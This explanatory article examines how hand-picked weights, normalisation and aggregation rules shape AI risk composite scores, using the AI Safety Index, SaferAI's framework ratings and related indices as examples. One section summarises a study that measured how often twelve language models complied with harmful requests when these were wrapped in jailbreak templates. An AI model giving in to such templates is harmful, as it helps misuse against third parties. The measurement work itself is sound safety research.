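# Measurement validity of hand-weighted composite scores in AI risk assessment

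## What is a hand-weighted composite score, and which AI risk assessments use one?

A composite score, or index, is one number that combines several separate observations under a stated rule. The best-known is probably the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income for each country. Most university rankings work in a similar way. Since 2023, researchers and advocacy groups have published several composites about artificial intelligence. Some grade the companies that develop AI models, some grade the models themselves, and some assign a risk score to a product in use.

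A composite score depends on which components the assessors include and how much weight they give each one. In most AI risk assessments, they set those weights by judgement. Readers still tend to treat the score like a thermometer reading, which reflects a single physical quantity, so a company with 2.66 looks safer to them than a company with 2.28.

### The formula and a worked example

Most composites are weighted sums:

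$$C = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_Kx_K$$

C is the composite score and K is the number of indicators. Each x is an indicator, an observed component such as a reviewer's grade or the rate at which a model refuses harmful requests. Each w is a weight, which sets how much one extra point on that indicator adds to the total. Authors usually make the weights sum to 1 so that C stays on the same scale as the indicators. Authors set a hand-picked weight by their own judgement, without estimating it from data or using a formal procedure to get it from experts.

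This example compares two invented AI systems, A and B, on three components of risk. Testers give each system 200 hazardous tasks, of which A completes 160 and B completes 80. They then send both systems harmful requests, and A refuses 80% while B refuses 30%. A has 5 million users and B has 4.5 million.

Tasks, percentages and users are different units, so they have to be converted to a common scale before they can be added, a step known as normalisation. Here the scale runs from 0 to 100, with higher numbers for more risk. Dangerous capability is the percentage of tasks completed, which is 80 for A and 40 for B. More refusals mean less risk, so subtracting the refusal rate from 100 gives the weakness of safeguards, which is 20 for A and 70 for B. Converting user numbers requires choosing a ceiling that counts as 100. With a ceiling of 10 million users, exposure is 50 for A and 45 for B.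 A ceiling of 20 million would halve both figures, and nothing in the data favours one ceiling over the other.

Suppose the authors now choose weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Component | Weight | A | A's contribution | B | B's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | 0.5 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Weakness of safeguards | 0.3 | 20 | 6 | 70 | 21 |
| Exposure | 0.2 | 50 | 10 | 45 | 9 |
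| Composite score | | | 56 | | 50 |

System A scores as riskier by 6 points. Its higher capability adds 20 points to the gap, its stronger safeguards subtract 15, and exposure adds 1. Combining indicators into one score is called aggregation. A sum is a compensatory form of aggregation, meaning that a good result on one indicator can offset a bad result on another. This seems reasonable if the safeguards block what the capability would make possible, but much less reasonable if one determined user can get around them. Other rules, such as multiplying the indicators or reporting only the worst one, allow less offsetting.

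A hand-weighted composite score is meant to measure risk, but the testers in the example observed only completed tasks, refusals and user counts. An attribute that people can only infer from indicators, as with risk here, is called a latent quantity, or construct. Intelligence and a country's "democracy level" are older examples.

Reliability and construct validity both matter for the inference, and people often confuse them. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that comes from stable differences between the things scored rather than from error. If the testers repeat everything next week and again get something near 56 for A and 50 for B, the score looks reliable. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading the score as a measure of the construct in its name. Repeating the test can't establish construct validity, because even a score based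 on the number of letters in each system's name would repeat perfectly.

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) published in 2008, is the standard manual for building composites. It was written mainly with country rankings in mind and sets out ten steps. In the first five, the builder defines the concept and its parts, selects data, fills in missing values, examines how the indicators vary together, and normalises them. The sixth step is to weight and aggregate the indicators. The builder then tests how far the result depends on the earlier choices, returns to the underlying data to see what drives the totals, compares the composite with other indicators, and presents the results, which is the only step a league table shows.

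### How the AI Safety Index arrives at a grade

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Summer 2026 edition, the fourth, covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral, and the Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 on the American grade-point scale (an A is 4.0 and an F is 0), and Mistral scored lowest, with 0.33.

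The Institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, from public documents and from a 35-question survey that five of the nine companies answered. They sorted the indicators into six domains:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators), on how companies test their models for dangerous capabilities
- Current Harms (9), on benchmark results, safeguards and the record of incidents
- Safety Frameworks (4), on the published policies for managing severe risks
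- Existential Safety (4), on plans and research for controlling far more capable systems
- Governance and Accountability (4), mostly on protection for whistleblowers
- Information Sharing (10), on transparency, voluntary commitments and lobbying

The indicators vary in kind. One records whether a company signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is a yes-or-no question. Another measures whether employees feel able to report safety concerns, which takes considerable interpretation. A third records whether the company answered the Institute's own survey. Several of the Current Harms indicators are scores from benchmark suites that other groups built.

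Each of the 37 indicators in this index is a collection of facts on a grading sheet, and the panel does not score it separately. Seven outside reviewers, among them the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, read the sheets for the domains that matched their expertise and gave each company one letter grade per domain. The Future of Life Institute, which uses the term "discretionary weights" on its web page for the index, set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain. One reviewer can give military contracts more weight than four benchmark results, and another can do the opposite. The weights are implicit in the reviewers' judgments and can differ from one reviewer to the next and perhaps from one company to the next.

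The Institute averages the reviewers' grades to get a company's score for each domain, then averages the domain scores to get the overall score. In the formula, the x's are the six domain scores and each w is one sixth. These equal weights are still hand-picked, and they count a company's plans for controlling very capable AI exactly as much as its openness about system prompts and voluntary pledges. The methodology section gives no argument for this choice. Because some domains have more indicators than others, the choice also affects how much each indicator counts. If a reviewer treated all indicators in a domain alike, each of the four under Safety Frameworks would make up about 4.2% of the overall score, and each of the ten under Information Sharing about 1.7%.

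Converting letters to numbers adds assumptions. Neighbouring grades on the American scale are mostly 0.3 or 0.4 apart, but D- and F are 0.7 apart, about twice any other step. Averages at the bottom of the table therefore depend heavily on whether a reviewer gave a D- or an F.

OpenAI's overall score is 2.28. The published scores and letters fit a rule that gives each company the highest letter whose value its score reaches, with a C+ starting at 2.3. The scorecard shows OpenAI with a C, down from a C+ in the previous edition, but the results text of the same report lists 2.28 as a C+. A difference of 0.02 grade points, in an average of several people's judgements, therefore determines whether OpenAI appears to have got worse over half a year.

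Readers can't tell from the main report how much the reviewers disagreed, because it gives no range, standard deviation or number of reviewers per domain, and the Institute keeps individual grades confidential. A domain score of 2.0 could come from three reviewers who all gave a C, or from an A, a C and an F. The written findings suggest some disagreement. On the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation. The Institute could have published a standard deviation for each domain without exposing anybody's grades, though confidentiality may well help reviewers to grade frankly.

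The missing spread matters most for comparisons between domains. Different reviewers graded different domains, so a strict panel would lower every company's grade in its domain. The report's finding that Existential Safety is the weakest domain across the industry could be partly due to who graded it, though the written comments there are scathing enough that this is unlikely to be the full explanation. Comparisons between companies within one domain are more reliable, if the same people graded all nine companies.

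The Future of Life Institute acknowledges in its limitations section a tension between letting experts weight the indicators as they see fit and keeping grades consistent across panelists and domains. It also acknowledges that a company that discloses little is hard to tell apart from one that does little. This second limitation bears directly on validity, because the overall grade could partly measure disclosure.

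### How SaferAI rates the safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI, sets its weights in nearly the opposite way. It is also narrower in scope, scoring only the frontier safety frameworks that twelve companies published after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. These are policies in which a developer explains how it will look for dangerous capabilities in its most advanced models and what it will do if it finds them.

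The assessment rates twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each rating is one of seven values: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A criterion that the framework never mentions gets 0%, one that it addresses partially and with little detail gets 25%, and one that it addresses well gets 75%. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". Each of the 780 ratings is published with the quotation and reasoning behind it.

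The criteria sit in a tree, with weights at every level. At the top are four dimensions at 25% each: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Risk identification splits again into known risks (40%), unknown risks (20%) and risk modelling (40%), where risk modelling means working out step by step how a capability could lead to harm. OpenAI scored 63%, 0% and 18% on the three, so its score for the dimension is

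0.4 × 63 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 18 = 32.4,

which the results table gives as 32%. There is one exception to the averaging. On some criteria a company can take the better of two routes, for example strong third-party verification in place of its own detailed proof that a measure works.

Stelling and colleagues set the weights according to their own assessment of how important each criterion is for managing risk. They published all the weights, so readers can calculate each criterion's share of the overall score by multiplying the weights at each level. Coverage of the main risks in the research literature accounts for half of the known-risks group, or 5% of the overall score. A commitment not to interfere with evaluators' findings accounts for about 0.19%. Equal weighting would have given each criterion about 1.5%. All twelve companies scored zero on non-interference, which lowered each company's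 overall score by less than a fifth of a percentage point. Readers who care a lot about independent testing might want a very different weight for that criterion, and they can see where to change it.

Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A further figure, called the peer ceiling, takes the highest score that any of the twelve companies achieved on each of the 65 criteria and combines these with the usual weights. It is 54%, three times the median and 20 percentage points above Anthropic's score.

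Board-level oversight, which has two equally weighted criteria, shows how the ceiling works. OpenAI and Naver scored 90% for a board committee that oversees risk decisions and 0% for a governing body outside the board. Anthropic scored 25% and 75%. No company gets more than 50% for the pair, but a company with OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's outside body would score 83%. The authors take the 54% ceiling as evidence that much higher scores are feasible now, because each component is already in some company's policy. This is reasonable within limits, since they also say they can't determine whether a practice that works at one company would work at another. Taking the top score out of twelve also tends to select cases where the raters were a little too generous, so the ceiling is probably somewhat too high.

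The ratings are single percentages with no uncertainty intervals. One researcher scored three of the dimensions and a second scored governance, then two more reviewed everything, and the team continued until disagreements were minimal. This procedure should catch mistakes, but it also removes the differences between raters before publication, and those differences would have been the obvious way to estimate the error. The team accepts that the line between "partially" addressed (25%) and "moderately" addressed (50%) is not always sharp. On a criterion with 5% of the weight, moving from one to the other changes the overall score by 1.25 points, which is more than the one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

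The 34% is a percentage of what the team describes as an aspirational benchmark, so the low scores partly reflect how young the field is. The team also rates only whether a commitment appears in the document, not whether the process behind it is well designed or whether the company follows it. A company could set its danger thresholds far too high and still score well for having them. The rating is therefore, at best, a measure of documented commitment, and some of the documents have since changed. The team assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. The team also discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

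The AI Safety Index and the SaferAI ratings overlap too much to serve as independent checks on each other. The Future of Life Institute took the indicator set for its Safety Frameworks domain from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence; its own panel did only the grading. The results still differ in places. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, 21% against 20%, because Meta's text makes firmer commitments. The Institute's panel gave Google DeepMind's framework a C and Meta's a C-. Updates to the frameworks between the two assessments may explain some of the difference.

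### Companies, models and deployed systems

Both of those scores rate companies, but others rate models. One is HELM Safety, a Stanford University benchmark that was among the indicators the Institute's reviewers saw under Current Harms. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent one, the Systemic Risk Index, which is built from 19 public benchmarks and applied to 18 models. Its four risk categories come from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The index has no official standing, however. The researchers, who work at universities, research institutes and a group called EuroSafeAI, present it as a way to inspect evidence and do not claim that it certifies legal compliance.

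The same model's failure can have different consequences in an email summariser than in a hospital's diagnostic software. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for particular vulnerabilities of AI systems in use, such as leaks of personal data. The score starts with likelihood and impact, then adds terms for the setting and its safeguards.

A score for one kind of object is weak evidence about another, and xAI is the clearest example. The Institute's panel ranked it seventh of nine, with an F. On Emmerson and colleagues' dashboard, which covers the same nine developers, xAI ranks third with 59.6 out of 100, ahead of Google. Meta ranks fourth on the Institute's list and seventh on the dashboard. The two lists agree on the top two and the bottom two. The differences in the middle need not be contradictions, because the dashboard records how xAI's models respond to test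 prompts, while the Institute's grade also covers whistleblower policy, governance and the company's record of incidents. Quoting either result as "xAI's safety score" would therefore be misleading.

The scales also run in different directions. High scores are good in the AI Safety Index, the framework ratings and, despite its name, the Systemic Risk Index, but bad in CORTEX and in the A and B example.

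| Score | Object scored | What it claims to measure | Who set the weights | Combining rule | Uncertainty shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, Future of Life Institute | Companies | How responsibly a company develops and deploys advanced AI | Each reviewer within a domain, at their own discretion; the Institute across domains, equally | Mean of reviewers' grades per domain, then mean of six domains | None in the main report; individual grades are confidential |
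| Framework ratings, Stelling and colleagues | Companies, through one published policy each | How far the policy commits to established risk management | The authors, by judged importance; 25% for each dimension | Weighted mean, with a better-of-two option on some criteria | No intervals with the scores; written reasons for every rating |
| HELM Safety, Stanford University | Models | Robustness, fairness and resistance to harmful behaviour, in the summary of the Future of Life Institute | Not stated in the Institute's main report | Not stated there | Not stated there |
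| Systemic Risk Index, Emmerson and colleagues | Models, with a summary by developer | Evidence on four categories of systemic risk | The authors, through their choice of benchmarks; users set the weight of model capability | Average or worst case within a category; the overall scores match a plain mean of the four categories before any capability weighting | A switch between average and worst case, and agreement between graders; no interval beside the overall scores |
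| CORTEX, Muhammad and colleagues | Vulnerabilities of deployed systems | Severity of a vulnerability in its setting | The authors, as defaults that users can change | Weighted sum of six terms | Median, 90th percentile and standard deviation from simulation |

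## What do the weights do to the score?

In a weighted sum, the ratio of two weights sets how many points of one indicator count as much as one point of the other. In the example of systems A and B, dangerous capability has a weight of 0.5 and exposure a weight of 0.2, so one extra point of capability adds as much to the score as 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 extra points of exposure. A point of capability is two of the 200 hazardous tasks, and a point of exposure is 100,000 users, given the ceiling of 10 million. The weights therefore make each extra hazardous task count as much as 125,000 extra users. Few assessors would defend that figure, and most would be surprised to learn that they had set it. They chose 0.5 because it looked about right for the component they thought mattered most.

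Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, argue that this confusion is built into the way people choose weights. In one common procedure, each expert spreads 100 tokens over the indicators, giving more to the more important ones. The organisers never ask how many points on one indicator would make up for a point lost on another, yet the weighted sum treats the tokens as answers to that question.

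### Effective weights

How much an indicator affects a ranking depends on its spread as well as its weight. If all companies score about the same on an indicator, it can't separate them, however large its weight. The effective weight takes this into account:

$$e_k = \frac{w_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_k, C)}{\mathrm{Var}(C)}$$

Var(C), the variance, measures how spread out the composite scores are. Cov(x_k, C), the covariance, measures how much indicator k and the composite rise and fall together. Because C is the sum of the weighted indicators, the effective weights always add up to 1.

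Suppose two uncorrelated indicators have weights of 0.5 each, and their standard deviations (the typical distance from the average) are 5 and 20 points. Each indicator contributes its squared weight times its squared standard deviation to the score's variance. This is 0.25 × 25 = 6.25 for the first and 0.25 × 400 = 100 for the second. The effective weights are therefore 6% and 94%, so the score mostly reflects the second indicator even though the assigned weights are equal. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would equalise the two contributions, but one point on the first indicator would then change the score as much as four points on the second. With these data, no choice of weights can give the indicators equal influence on the ranking and also make a point on each count equally.

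The Systemic Risk Index shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Emmerson and colleagues in effect give each of its four categories 25%, but applying the formula to their published scores for developers gives effective weights of 34% for weapons of mass destruction, 30% for cyber offence, 22% for loss of control and 14% for harmful manipulation. The developers' scores range from 9.4 to 85.7 on weapons but only from 26.7 to 59.8 on manipulation. Weapons count more than twice as much as manipulation in the ranking because the chosen benchmarks happen to put the developers further apart on weapons, not because anyone decided they should.

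Correlation between indicators also changes their effective weights. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who scores staff on publications, teaching and administration, with equal weights and equal spreads. Teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, and neither correlates with publications. The effective weights are 23% for publications and 39% for each of the others, rather than a third each, because the two correlated indicators tend to move the total in the same direction.

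Effective weights can be negative or larger than 100%. With only two systems, each component's effective weight is its contribution to the gap divided by the gap. For A and B, the components contributed 20, −15 and 1 points to a gap of 6, so their effective weights are 333%, −250% and 17%. Paruolo and colleagues object that such a quantity can't be a true share of the variance.

Effective weights also depend on which companies are being compared. Every company in SaferAI's ratings scored zero on non-interference with evaluators, so that criterion has an effective weight of zero, and would still have it if SaferAI gave it half of the total weight. Independent evaluation can still be important, because effective weights only help explain why one company ranks above another. The exchange rates are the better guide to how far a company falls short of a standard.

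### Six well-known indices

Paruolo and colleagues tested how well stated weights match influence in six published indices, two of them editions of the Human Development Index. In place of the effective weight they used the "main effect", the share of the composite's variance that would disappear, on average, if one indicator could be held fixed:

$$S_k = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[C \mid x_k]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(C)}$$

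E[C | x_k] is the average composite score among units with a given value of indicator k. A smooth curve fitted to the composite against each indicator estimates this average, and the indicator's main effect is the share of the composite's variance that the curve accounts for. If the curve is a straight line, the main effect is the squared correlation between indicator and composite. Main effects are never negative and they capture curved relationships, but they overlap when indicators correlate, so they can add up to far more than 1.

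The test then takes the indicator with the largest stated weight as a reference. For every other indicator, it divides the weight by the reference weight and the main effect by the reference main effect, then compares the two ratios. The largest difference across indicators is the discrepancy, and zero means a perfect match.

| Index | Stated weights | Main effects | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
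| Human Development Index, 2010 | Three at 1/3 | 0.84 to 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Index of African Governance | Five at 20% | 0.50 to 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Academic Ranking of World Universities, 2008 | Six at 10% or 20% | 0.65 to 0.88 | 0.36 |
| Times Higher Education Supplement ranking, 2008 | Six, from 5% to 40% | 0.12 to 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Human Development Index, 2009 | Four, from 11% to 33% | 0.78 to 0.84 | 0.63 |
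| Sustainable Society Index | Five at 1/7 or 2/7 | 0.04 to 0.64 | 0.91 |

The two largest discrepancies between weights and main effects have opposite causes. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the four indicators have correlations of 0.70 to 0.81. Income has three times the weight of school enrolment, but their main effects are 0.84 and 0.81 because each indicator puts the countries in roughly the same order. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, some components correlate negatively, down to −0.62. "Sustainable use of resources" and "sustainable world" have the same weight, but their main effects are 0.64 and 0.06. Countries that do well on one component tend to do badly on another, so the two cancel when added.

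The discrepancy is a flawed measure because main effects grow with the square of a weight. If two uncorrelated indicators have equal spreads and weights in the ratio 2 to 1, their main effects are in the ratio 4 to 1, which gives a discrepancy of 0.25 even though nothing is wrong with the index. However, squaring alone can't produce a discrepancy above 0.25, and five of the six indices exceed that.

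For the five indices other than the 2010 Human Development Index, Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights that would give each component its intended influence. For four of them, the only solution included negative weights, which would lower a country's or university's score for doing well. The fifth, the Sustainable Society Index, would need weights of 0.16 and 0.41 for its two most important components to have equal influence, and it would be hard to explain to readers that such different weights express equal importance.

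### Normalisation and double counting

A weight applies to an indicator after normalisation, so changing the indicator's scale changes the trade-off between indicators, just as changing the weight would. In the A and B score, raising the exposure ceiling to 20 million users makes one hazardous task count as much as 250,000 users, twice as many as before, even though the published weights stay the same.

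The most common method in composites is min-max scaling, which gives the worst unit in the pool 0 and the best unit 100:

$$x = 100 \times \frac{\text{raw value} - \text{worst}}{\text{best} - \text{worst}}$$

The worst and best values can also be fixed reference points. When they come from the pool, one outlier can stretch the scale and push the other values close together. The main alternative, standardisation, subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. This gives all indicators the same spread, but the exchange rates between them still shift whenever the pool changes, and their correlations don't change.

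Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, provides an AI safety case with enough published data to check. The study measures how often twelve language models comply with harmful requests, first in plain form and then wrapped in jailbreak templates, which are texts designed to get a model past its refusals. An appendix combines four sub-scores into a composite safety score:

- the attack success rate on the wrapped prompts
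- the share of replies that are neither a clear refusal nor a clear compliance
- the uplift, which is the rise in the success rate from plain to wrapped prompts
- the gap between the success rates for cybercrime and for weapons-related requests

Pal scales each of the four sub-scores from 0 to 100 across the twelve models, multiplies them together and takes the fourth root. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro scores 100, Mixtral-8x7B scores about 58, and the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, scores 0.

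Each sub-score reflects a model's place in the pool of tested models. On wrapped prompts, the success rate runs from 9.4% for Gemini-2.5-Pro to 70.8% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, and Llama-3.1-70B, at 17.4%, gets a sub-score of 87. If Pal had tested only the six larger models, the worst rate would have been Mixtral's 41.0%, and Llama's 17.4% would have given it a sub-score of 75. Mixtral would have scored 0 on this component and, because the composite is a product, its composite would have dropped from 58 to 0 without any change in its behavior.

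The scaling also sets an unstated exchange rate between unclear replies and successful attacks. Unclear replies range from 0.6% to 31.1%, about half the range of the success rate. One percentage point of unclear replies therefore moves the unclear-reply sub-score by 3.3 points, while one percentage point of successful attacks moves the attack sub-score by 1.6. It seems unlikely that anyone would deliberately count unclear replies twice as heavily as compliance with harmful requests.

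The composite also counts some of the same evidence twice. Uplift is the wrapped success rate minus the plain one, and because the plain rates are all fairly low, uplift and the wrapped rate correlate at 0.996. Each of the four sub-scores has a weight of 25%, so half of the total weight goes to what is nearly a single measurement. The pair's share of the variance can be larger still. In a plain sum of four indicators with equal spreads, where two are practically identical and the others are uncorrelated, the identical pair would account for two thirds of the variance. Pal points out both the dependence on the pool and the double counting, and offers the score only as a description of each model's profile. A reader who sees a score of 58 in a summary table wouldn't see those warnings.

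When indicators overlap, each extra one adds weight to whatever it shares with the others. This double counting is easy to spot when one indicator is calculated from another, but harder when a composite contains five benchmarks that different teams built from overlapping sets of harmful prompts, or several governance criteria that a company meets by publishing a single document. The number of indicators per topic often reflects how much material was available, so easily measured topics gain weight that nobody assigned to them.

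### Adding or multiplying

The main alternative to a weighted sum, or arithmetic mean, is the weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the indicators and uses the weights as exponents:

$$C = x_1^{w_1} \times x_2^{w_2} \times \dots \times x_K^{w_K}$$

With a geometric mean, the exchange rate between capability and safeguard weakness depends on the system's scores. In the arithmetic score, one point of capability is always worth 0.5 ÷ 0.3 = 1.67 points of safeguard weakness. In the geometric score, it is worth 0.42 points for system A, whose safeguards are strong, and 2.9 points for system B, whose safeguards are weak. *Robust measurement of innovation performances in Europe* (Corrente, Garcia-Bernabeu and colleagues, 2019) notes that the geometric mean limits compensation but still permits it. With equal weights, for example, doubling one indicator exactly offsets halving another.

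The change of rule reverses the order of A and B. With the same data and the same weights:

| Rule | A | B | Riskier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the risk scores | 56 | 50 | A |
| Geometric mean of the risk scores | 48.0 | 48.4 | B |
| Geometric mean of the safety scores (100 minus risk) | 36.4 | 47.9 | A |

The last row shows that the geometric mean can change which system looks riskier, depending on whether high numbers mean risk or safety. People usually recommend it because a very low value on one indicator pulls the whole score down, so good results elsewhere can't hide a serious weakness. That holds when high numbers are good. On a risk scale low numbers are good, so A's one excellent result, the 20 for weakness of safeguards, pulls its risk score down sharply. When the components are converted to safety scores, A's low value is its 20 for capability, which pulls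 its safety score down instead. The arithmetic mean ranks the systems the same way on both scales, since the conversion gives safety scores of 44 and 50 and A remains the riskier system.

Multiplying risk components makes sense, though, if harm requires a capable system, a failed safeguard and a user who wants to cause it, because a zero on any of the three should then mean zero risk. Adding them would still give a harmless system with millions of users a risk above zero. The score's designers should decide whether harm requires all three before they see which system multiplying favours. The choice between adding and multiplying sometimes matters little. The Human Development Index switched from adding to multiplying in 2010, and when Paruolo and colleagues recalculated that edition as a sum, its three components were just as balanced.

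The Systemic Risk Index uses a geometric mean to bring in model capability:

$$\text{score}(w) = s^{1-w}(100-c)^w$$

Here s is the safety score from the benchmarks, and c is the model's capability on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, itself a composite of benchmark results. Users of the dashboard set w with a slider. A model with s = 80 and c = 60 scores 80 at w = 0, which reflects only how it behaved in the tests. At w = 1 it scores 40, which reflects only its capability and would be the same if the model had complied with every harmful request. At w = 0.5 it scores √(80 × 40) = 56.6.

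A weaker and less careful model, with s = 60 and c = 30, would score 60, 64.8 and 70 at the same three settings. It looks worse than the first model at w = 0 and better at w = 0.5. Neither order is wrong, because the slider changes what the score measures. At one end the score measures how readily a model does harmful things, and at the other how little harm it could do if it tried. A score at a halfway setting is harder to interpret. Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge that the order can change substantially as the slider moves. In their survey of 21 users, 20 gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 when asked whether they understood what the displayed score represents, but only 14 did so on the item about weights. These ratings are self-reported and, if anything, probably overstate how well users understood.

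The dashboard's worst-case setting limits compensation much more sharply. It takes the model's lowest score on each test item across several wordings and scenarios, then averages those scores. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.7 Flash are almost level under ordinary averaging, at 72.4, 72.4 and 72.3, but score 35.8, 50.3 and 49.3 under the worst-case rule. Ordinary averaging had let the Llama model's good responses offset its bad responses to the same request in other words. An attacker can try again with a different wording, so the worst-case score seems more relevant to deliberate misuse, although the minimum of several noisy results tends to be too low.

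### When the weights hardly matter

With the right kind of data, very different weights give nearly the same result. The statistician Samuel Wilks proved a version of this in 1938. As *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) summarises it, virtually any combination of indicators gives the same prediction once there are enough of them, all pointing in the right direction and positively correlated.

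A small calculation shows why. Suppose one team weights three indicators at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another team reverses the priorities to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The indicators have equal spreads, and every pair of them correlates at r. Multiplying the two teams' weights indicator by indicator and adding up gives 0.10 + 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.29. Multiplying each team's weights by themselves gives 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. Everything else in the covariance and the variances comes from pairs of different indicators and is proportional to r, so the correlation between the two composites is

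$$\frac{0.29 + 0.71r}{0.38 + 0.62r}$$

If the scores follow a normal distribution, this correlation also determines how often the two teams would rank a randomly chosen pair of systems in opposite orders.

| Correlation between indicators | Correlation between the two composites | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 10% |
| 0 | 0.76 | 22% |
| −0.3 | 0.40 | 37% |

Even with a correlation as high as 0.95, three or four of the 36 pairs in a table of nine companies would swap order. The swaps would mostly be between companies close together in the table, which is also where readers look for a change of rank.

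Adding indicators makes the two composites agree more closely, provided that the indicators correlate positively. With thirty indicators, ten at each of three weights in the same proportions as before, the composites correlate at 0.99 when r is 0.6 and at 0.94 when r is 0.1. When r is zero, the correlation stays at 0.76 however many indicators there are. Indicators of AI risk could correlate negatively, because developers have good reason to put their strongest safeguards on their most capable models. High capability would then go with low safeguard weakness, as it does in system A. The choice between a weight of 0.5 and one of 0.2 matters most when indicators correlate negatively.

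Wainer's own result is about how much predictive accuracy is lost when the regression weights that best predict an outcome are all replaced by the same number. For k uncorrelated, standardised predictors whose best weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, he put the average loss from using 0.5 throughout at k/96 of the outcome's variance. The correct figure is k/48, because the loss for each predictor is the squared error in its weight, which averages 1/48 over that interval. For three predictors, this raises the loss from about 3% of the variance to about 6%, but his conclusion that equal weights lose little accuracy still holds. Wainer adds that equal weights often predict new cases better, because regression weights partly fit chance patterns in the sample they came from and equal weights can't.

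The best-known defence of simple weights is *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), by the psychologist Robyn Dawes. An improper model uses weights that are not optimised, such as intuitive or equal weights. In one example, Dawes tried to predict faculty ratings of 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon from three facts known at admission: a test score, undergraduate grades, and how selective the student's college was. Predictions using regression weights had a correlation of 0.38 with the ratings on new data, compared with 0.48 for equal weights. The correlation for the admissions committee's own judgements was 0.19, though that figure is based on only 23 students. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing the right variables but bad at combining them, so a simple sum of well-chosen indicators will often predict better than an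 expert's overall impression.

That is some support for hand-weighted AI scores and some evidence against leaving the combination to each reviewer's discretion. But it applies only under two conditions. One is that the direction of each indicator is known, so that a higher value points to a higher outcome whatever the other indicators show. Uplift in Pal's composite fails this condition. If two models have the same success rate on wrapped prompts, the one with the larger uplift complied less often with the plain prompts. It is therefore the safer model, but it gets the lower sub-score. Reported incidents are also ambiguous, because a long list may mean that a company is careless or that it reports honestly.

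The other condition is a criterion, an outcome to check the predictions against, such as the faculty ratings Dawes used. He also considers cases with no measurable outcome, such as a student's professional fulfilment twenty years later, and suggests that a simple sum of sensible indicators is still reasonable there. But the evidence that such sums work comes from cases where researchers could measure the outcome. AI risk scores have no comparable record of harms to predict. If two weightings of the same indicators correlate at 0.95, choosing between them makes little difference to the ranking, but both could be poor measures of risk.

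## When does a composite score measure a latent quantity?

Temperature once posed much the same measurement problem as AI risk does now. People had a rough sense of it but no true values against which to check an instrument. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes how people came to trust the thermometer anyway. The height of the mercury column rose and fell with how hot things felt, different observers agreed on the reading, and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading each time. By the time kinetic theory related the expansion of mercury to heat, the thermometer had replaced touch, the standard by which people had first judged it.

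### What makes a measure valid

The psychologists Cronbach and Meehl applied the same reasoning to tests of personality and ability. When no single outcome can show whether a test works, the construct gets its meaning from the laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. They called these laws a nomological network. To test a measure, researchers derive predictions from the network and check them, including predictions that two things will be unrelated.

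Their main illustration is an invented test X, which supposedly measures proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam, at 0.45 with fellow students' ratings of their tenseness, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. The correlation with sweating might also mean that X measures academic ambition, but this is unlikely because the scores barely correlate with social class or career aims.

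The obvious rival explanation for an AI company's safety grade is how much the company discloses, as the Future of Life Institute acknowledges. Cronbach and Meehl show how to limit the share of a score that such a rival could explain. They suppose that a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which by definition is not part of creativity, and at 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires some creativity. Squaring the correlations suggests that at least 16% of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity and, more tentatively, that at least 36% is relevant. The share due to creativity is then between 36% and 84%.

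If a safety grade correlated at 0.7 with the number of documents a company publishes, the same reasoning would treat 49% of the grade's variance (0.7 squared) as irrelevant to safety. That assumes safety is unrelated to openness, but a careful company may well publish more because it has more to show. The assessors have to decide whether openness is part of what they mean by safety before they can do the calculation.

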